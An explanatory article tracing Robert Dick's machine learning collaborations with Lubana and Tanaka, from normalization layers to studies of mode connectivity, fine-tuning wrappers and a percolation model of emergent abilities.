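Tanaka's website lists a physics degree from Kyoto University and a Harvard doctorate in applied physics, followed by a postdoctoral post at Stanford. His early papers covered subjects such as colloids and the spread of genes through a population. In 2020 he became a group leader at NTT Research, a California laboratory owned by the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. In 2021 he co-wrote papers that used symmetry and conservation laws, standard tools of physics, to study how networks learn. That approach fits well with gradient flow, which treats training as motion.

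Tanaka's first joint paper with Lubana and Dick appears to be *Beyond BatchNorm*, from June 2021. It is about normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to keep training stable. The most popular kind, BatchNorm, uses the average and spread of the signals across a batch of training examples, and works poorly when the batch is small. Researchers had proposed many replacements, each with its own failures. Lubana, Dick and Tanaka (2021) studied ten kinds of layer and trained hundreds of models to find out whether the properties that explain BatchNorm's success could also predict when a replacement would work.

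Much of the answer depends on GroupNorm, a method that divides a layer's channels (the outputs of its filters) into groups and rescales each group separately for every example. It becomes Instance Normalization when each group has one channel, and LayerNorm when a single group contains all the channels.

Larger groups make the signals for different pictures more alike, which slows learning. Lubana and colleagues proved that the number of independent ways in which these signals can vary is at least proportional to √(width / group size), where width is the number of channels. For a layer with 256 channels, the square root is 16 with groups of one channel, 4 with groups of 16 and 1 with a single group of all 256. Very small groups produce large gradients in the early layers, which can make training unstable. The best group size is therefore a compromise between speed and stability.

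The team also explained why some replacements fail in ResNets, a common type of network in which each block adds its output to its input. With GroupNorm, each block adds about 1 to the variance of the signal, so a variance of 1 grows to about 21 after 20 blocks. With methods that rescale the weights instead of the signals, the variance grows exponentially unless the designer changes the blocks. For example, if each block doubled the variance, 20 blocks would multiply it by about a million.

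The proofs apply to networks with random weights, before any training, and do not cover two layers designed by an automated search. Training runs on CIFAR-100 still showed the predicted pattern, with slow learning under LayerNorm and instability under Instance Normalization. Labatie and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about LayerNorm around the same time. The introduction to *Beyond BatchNorm* doesn't mention embedded devices, so by 2021 Dick was co-writing papers that studied how networks learn for its own sake.

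### Lubana's training and the funding

Lubana did part of the normalization research as an intern at NTT Research. He received his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from Michigan in 2024, according to a biography from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. His thesis, according to the same biography, was about why attempts to regulate the risks of AI might fail, for instance because a model suddenly gains new abilities.

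Dick was very probably Lubana's doctoral adviser, since Lubana studied in Dick's department and the two had published together since 2018. Tanaka's role is less clear. His laboratory hosted Lubana's internship, and the biography names him and David Krueger as joint advisers, but for Lubana's next position, at Harvard's Center for Brain Science. Lubana's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, now lists him at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

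Lubana is first author on the foveation, pruning and normalization papers. First authors in this field usually do most of the work, so the papers are better evidence of what Dick supported and helped with than of ideas Dick originated.

The National Science Foundation's Division of Computer and Network Systems funded at least part of the work in the pruning paper, which acknowledges award CNS-2008151.

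Lubana and Dick also studied what happens when a trained network learns something new. They wrote a 2021 preprint with Puja Trivedi, listed in the bibliography dblp, on quadratic regularizers. These add a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of each weight's distance from its old value, so moving a weight twice as far quadruples its penalty. A 2022 paper by the same three and Danai Koutra, listed in ML Anthology, examines how such penalties prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. Lubana and Dick soon took up a similar question with Tanaka, about what fine-tuning does to a network.

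### Papers with Li Shang and Qin Lv

Dick also did machine learning research without Lubana. He and six co-authors, including Yawen Zhang and Qin Lv, wrote a 2019 paper on forecasting the next day's air quality, using neural networks to combine different types of data.

Dick then published two more theoretical papers at ICLR with Lv and Li Shang, his co-founder at Stryd. The 2022 paper is about disentanglement, which means getting a network to represent different properties of its input, such as an object's shape and colour, separately. The 2023 paper is about networks with more weights than they need to fit their data. It uses the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. When this condition holds, that amount shrinks at least exponentially under gradient flow.

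Dick probably did not lead these projects. He is seventh of ten authors on the 2022 paper and seventh of twelve on the 2023 one, and Shang is last on both, where the senior researcher is usually listed. Lubana co-wrote far more of Dick's work in the field. Of the 22 entries under Dick's name in ML Anthology, 19 also list Lubana, although several are duplicates or earlier versions of the same paper.

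## Papers with Hidenori Tanaka on fine-tuning and emergence, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, Dick, Lubana and Tanaka studied whether fine-tuning changes a neural network's mechanisms or just its answers. They use "mechanism" for the features a network relies on, such as an object's shape or its background. A network can answer correctly while relying on the wrong feature. If most training photographs of fish show water, the network may learn to recognise water, and will then fail on a fish in someone's hands.

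### Paths between trained networks

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, approached this through the geometry of the loss. Researchers had found that a simple path of low loss often joins two separately trained settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂. This is mode connectivity. The simplest path is a straight line:

θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ₁ + t × θ₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the weights change gradually from the first setting to the second. There is a barrier if the loss at any point along the way exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

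Some barriers mean very little, because they separate networks that compute exactly the same thing. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might multiply its input by a × b. If the correct output equals the input, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both work perfectly. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, so the output is always 0 and the loss is high. Larger networks have similar symmetries, mainly because the order of their units doesn't matter, so the team also checked for barriers after rearranging the units of one network to match the other.

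Lubana and colleagues call a network invariant to a feature if changing that feature does not raise the network's loss. They call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same features. By this definition, a network that ignores backgrounds is not mechanistically similar to one that depends on them, even if both score 95% on ordinary photographs.

To test this, the team added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to CIFAR-10 pictures, in a position that indicated the correct category. Networks readily learn such a cue because it is simpler than the shape of a cat or a plane. The team found curved paths of low loss, but no straight ones, between networks trained with the box and networks trained without it.

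They conjectured that if no straight path of low loss joins two networks, after allowing for symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms. The general claim remains a conjecture, although they write in the abstract that they "demonstrate" it. They showed that it holds for a small network on simplified data and supported it with experiments on larger networks. The converse does not hold, because a straight path of low loss can sometimes join networks with different mechanisms, for example when the mechanisms are about equally simple.

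The conjecture matters for fine-tuning because fine-tuning usually takes small steps, which tend to leave a straight path back to the original network. In the team's experiments, networks with such a path usually kept their original mechanisms. In one test, the team trained a network on images, 60% of which carried the box, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean images. They compared this with their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT).

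| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | CBFT |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the category | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Original box on a different picture | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks score almost equally well on clean images but differ in the last two rows. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still mostly chose the category the box indicated, even when the picture showed something else. In the last row a low score is better, because the box's category counts as the "correct" answer there. Random guessing would score 10%.

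CBFT adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the network towards weights that are separated from its starting weights by a barrier on the straight line between them. The other brings the network's average internal signals for images with the box closer to those for images of the same category without it, so that the new mechanism does not depend on the box. Tanaka told NTT Research (2023) that ordinary fine-tuning "is just exploring the valley", while CBFT goes over the mountain.

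The comparison slightly favours CBFT, which also trains on images with the box, while ordinary fine-tuning uses only clean ones. CBFT was less successful on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the training images had a cue, the corrected network still scored 72.9% with the cue and only 23.2% with it randomized. A much larger learning rate (the size of each training step) can also change a network's mechanism, but it may destroy much of what the network has learned. All the cues were artificial, so Tanaka's suggestion that CBFT could help with biased credit limits goes well beyond the experiments.

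Juneja and colleagues independently found in 2022 that language networks without a straight path between them relied on different features of a text. NTT Research (2025) describes a method that uses the same geometry to merge three or more networks after matching their units, and the merged network improves as more networks are added. This supports the practical value of straight paths, but it doesn't test whether networks without one use different mechanisms.

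### Wrappers around old abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning creates new abilities or mostly adjusts existing ones. Because outsiders rarely know exactly what commercial language models learned before fine-tuning, the team trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

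In the main experiment, a network first learned several tasks, including counting how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. The team then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, they planted a shortcut by giving each string exactly one more *b* than *a*. If a string has four *a*s, the network can then get the right answer, five, by counting the *a*s and adding 1. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. It fails on strings without the shortcut, so the network would still answer five for a string with four *a*s and seven *b*s.

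Whether the network took the shortcut depended on its earlier training. If counting *b* had made up only 0.1% of its counting practice, it generally did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. With more of this earlier practice, it learned to count *b* properly, as long as the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings.

The team then looked for the old ability inside networks that seemed to have lost it:

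- **Pruning:** after fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons (single units) brought back the ability to count *a*. Accuracy on the new task fell correspondingly.
- **Probing:** a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal signals, could still recover the number of *a*s in most cases. It did clearly worse only when the network had little practice with *b* and the team used the larger of two learning rates.
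- **Retraining:** after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, networks with plenty of earlier practice at *b* relearned to count *a* in 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison network that had originally learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps, and a larger learning rate, to learn to count *a*.

The pruning result is the most convincing evidence for wrappers, because so few neurons made the difference. The retraining result is weaker when the network has had little practice at the new task, which is when wrappers appear. In that case the advantage was only 3,000 steps against 4,500.

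Jain and colleagues say a network has an ability if a linear readout from any of its layers gives the right answer, so a network can keep an ability that it never shows in its output. This definition is reasonable for studying what fine-tuning erases, but someone interested only in a network's behaviour could fairly say that the ability was gone until retraining restored it.

The team used a tool called Tracr to write the counting program directly into a transformer, then repeated the counting test on it. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the transformer still attended to *a*. This changed only when they used both a larger learning rate and data without the shortcut. Tests on small models that write short stories also supported the main conclusion.

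Companies use fine-tuning to make language models safer. If fine-tuning adds only a wrapper, the unwanted ability remains, and later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose could bring it back into use. Jain and colleagues therefore called for methods that remove unsafe abilities more thoroughly.

Much later work on large models agrees with the general idea. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) says a dominant view is that fine-tuning on example answers mainly brings out abilities the model already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports strong reasoning after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, and argues that the model could already reason and merely learned to write its reasoning out. That explanation is plausible, but the small number of examples can't by itself show what the model could do before fine-tuning.

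The effect is harder to measure in large models. *TuCo* (2025) notes that the analysis by Jain and colleagues required researchers to examine each network manually, and proposes an automatic way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response in models with billions of weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) still investigates the difference between teaching a model an ability and bringing out one it already has, and offers a mathematical framework for doing so.

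The safety warning has support too, though the size of the problem is uncertain. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) agree that fine-tuning can make a model less safe. But they found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety tests incoherently, that automated judges are unreliable on such answers, and that the conclusion can change with the choice of test or judge. It seems likely that fine-tuning often leaves old abilities in place in large models, but it is much less clear that it does so through a few removable neurons, as in the counting task.

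### Sudden abilities and percolation

Large language models sometimes gain an ability suddenly as their data, size or computing power grows, which researchers call emergence. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, a 2023 workshop paper by Maya Okawa, Lubana, Dick and Tanaka, offered a partial explanation based on image generators trained on artificial data. A task that combines several skills requires all of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each skill. If a task needs four independent skills, a network that gets each right half the time succeeds in 6% of attempts, while one that gets each right 90% of the time succeeds in 66%.

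Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, took up the subject again with a more general theory. Business Wire (2025) lists the paper among NTT's contributions to the ICLR conference in Singapore in April 2025. Lubana and colleagues argued that researchers had used the word "emergence" without defining it, and proposed three conditions:

1. Performance on a task that needs the ability improves nonlinearly, in practice often suddenly.
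2. Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
3. The network learns some structure in the data that the ability depends on, and the ability improves as it does so.

This definition is modeled on physics. When water freezes, its molecules form a regular lattice, and many of the water's properties change together. The lattice explains these changes, so physicists measure how far it has formed. Lubana and colleagues wanted an equivalent measure for networks.

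They built an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Its grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech, and other rules limit which words can go together. In their English example, a tall man can walk to a building but a telephone can't. A small transformer learned to write valid sentences, unscramble sentences and build sentences from given words. It received new sentences at every step, so it could not memorise a fixed set.

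The network learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling and building sentences. Its accuracy at matching entities with descriptions stayed slightly above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes until roughly 10,000 steps, then began to climb, eventually reaching 30 to 35%. The team estimated that memorised pairs could account for no more than 15 to 20% at the start of this climb, and concluded that the network had begun to infer pairs it had never seen.

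Percolation offers an explanation of how it could do this. Suppose the training data link *man* with *walk* and *stoic*, *lawyer* with *walk*, and *telephone* with *ring*. No sentence describes a stoic lawyer, but a chain leads from *lawyer* to *walk* to *man* to *stoic*. No chain leads from *lawyer* to *ring*. The team wrote the links as a table D, with a row for each entity, a column for each property, and a 1 wherever the data contain the pair. The product D × Dᵀ × D, where Dᵀ is D with rows and columns swapped, counts the three-link routes from each entity to each property, giving 1 for *lawyer* and *stoic* and 0 for *lawyer* and *ring*.

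With few links, the network of words consists of many small clusters, and most chains soon end. Above a threshold, one large cluster appears. A short calculation shows where this happens if there are E entities and K properties and each possible link exists with probability p. An entity has on average p × K properties, and each of those leads to about p × E other entities. Two steps along the links therefore multiply the number of entities reached by p² × E × K. If this is below 1, the chains die out. If it is above 1, they keep growing. The threshold is

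p = 1 / √(E × K)

and the expected number of links at that point is p × E × K = √(E × K).

With 100 entities and 400 properties, the threshold is √40,000 = 200 links, or 0.5% of the 40,000 possible links. Each entity then has an average of 2 properties, and each property is linked to an average of 0.5 entities, so the product of the two averages is 1. Quadrupling the number of properties to 1,600 only doubles the threshold, to 400 links.

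If the network sees new pairs at a steady rate, the step at which it begins to generalise should also grow with the square root of the number of properties, K. The team tested this by varying K. When they divided the training steps by √K, the points at which the network began to improve at matching descriptions lined up, as predicted.

The ability to unscramble sentences with descriptions did not follow the prediction. The number of steps before it appeared grew in proportion to K^1.5, where K is the number of properties, so four times as many properties meant eight times as many steps. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues could not explain this but suspected an interaction with other things the network was learning. The theory therefore predicts how one transition shifts, but not the exact step at which it occurs or when a more complex ability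 will follow. The match between theory and experiment comes from comparing rescaled curves, and Lubana and colleagues call it qualitative.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that emergence is an artefact of how researchers score models. For example, if an answer has five words and only a perfect answer counts, a steady rise in accuracy per word from 80% to 95% makes the share of perfect answers jump from 33% to 77%. Partial credit would make the improvement look gradual.

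Lubana and colleagues replied that partial credit can also mislead. For example, if a model is asked for 10 + 11, a score that averages the errors in each digit rates 22 and 11 as equally good, though 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. In their own experiments, sudden changes also appeared in the loss and in scores that give partial credit. This is good evidence that some jumps are real, but it doesn't show that any particular jump reported for a large language model was real.

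The paper left open whether the theory could predict new abilities in publicly available language models. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend this general style of research, arguing that simple, solvable settings can give insight into realistic networks, as the hydrogen atom did in physics. They admit that theory still plays little part in everyday engineering. They support the approach, not the percolation model in particular, and their support isn't fully independent, since Kunin had published with Tanaka in 2021.

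### Dick's part in the papers

Dick's documented role in the mode connectivity and fine-tuning papers was advisory. According to the mode connectivity paper's contribution statement, Lubana, Krueger and Tanaka developed the question, and Lubana and Bigelow led the experiments. Lubana also led the theoretical analysis and refined it with Tanaka, with input from Krueger and Dick. Dick also helped refine the paper. For the fine-tuning paper, Jain and colleagues name Krueger as the main senior adviser, with input from Dick and three others. Lubana conceived that project's direction. The percolation paper lists Lubana and Kawaguchi as equal first authors.

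ML Anthology lists Dick as a co-author with Lubana and Tanaka on three 2024 conference papers. The papers examine how transformers combine skills, how they reason in steps, and how language models respond to random binary sequences.

Some of the joint papers discuss the risks of AI directly. The percolation paper, which has four authors, calls an understanding of emergence crucial for regulation because regulators need to anticipate what a system will be able to do. A paper with eight authors calls for better ways to remove unsafe abilities. Because both statements were made jointly, neither is good evidence of Dick's personal views. NTT Research quoted Tanaka and his laboratory's director on the mode connectivity paper, but not Dick.

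### Work since 2025

Besides the percolation paper, Dick has an April 2025 patent on a way to determine power and technique in two-legged motion. The patent database page *Robert P. Dick* lists him, Li Shang and four others as inventors. The patent very probably comes from their work at Stryd. Patents often take years to issue, so the research is likely older.

The University of Michigan's *All ECE Faculty* page lists only "Embedded systems" under Dick's research interests. The page is undated, but his title there is professor, so the entry probably dates from after his promotion in 2024.

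Dick and the ecologists Fernanda Valdovinos and Paul Glaum planned devices that combined embedded systems with machine learning to observe pollinators in remote places for long periods without human help. MICDE still describes the project in the present tense, but its description is evidently out of date because it gives Dick's title as associate professor. MICDE funded the project in the second round of its Catalyst Grants, which it says gave seven projects between $80,000 and $90,000 each. The first round was in April 2017, according to insideHPC's *Catalyst Grants Foster Innovative Projects in Computational Science* (2017), and a later round of four projects followed MICDE's call during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. The pollinator grant therefore most likely dates from 2018 or 2019.
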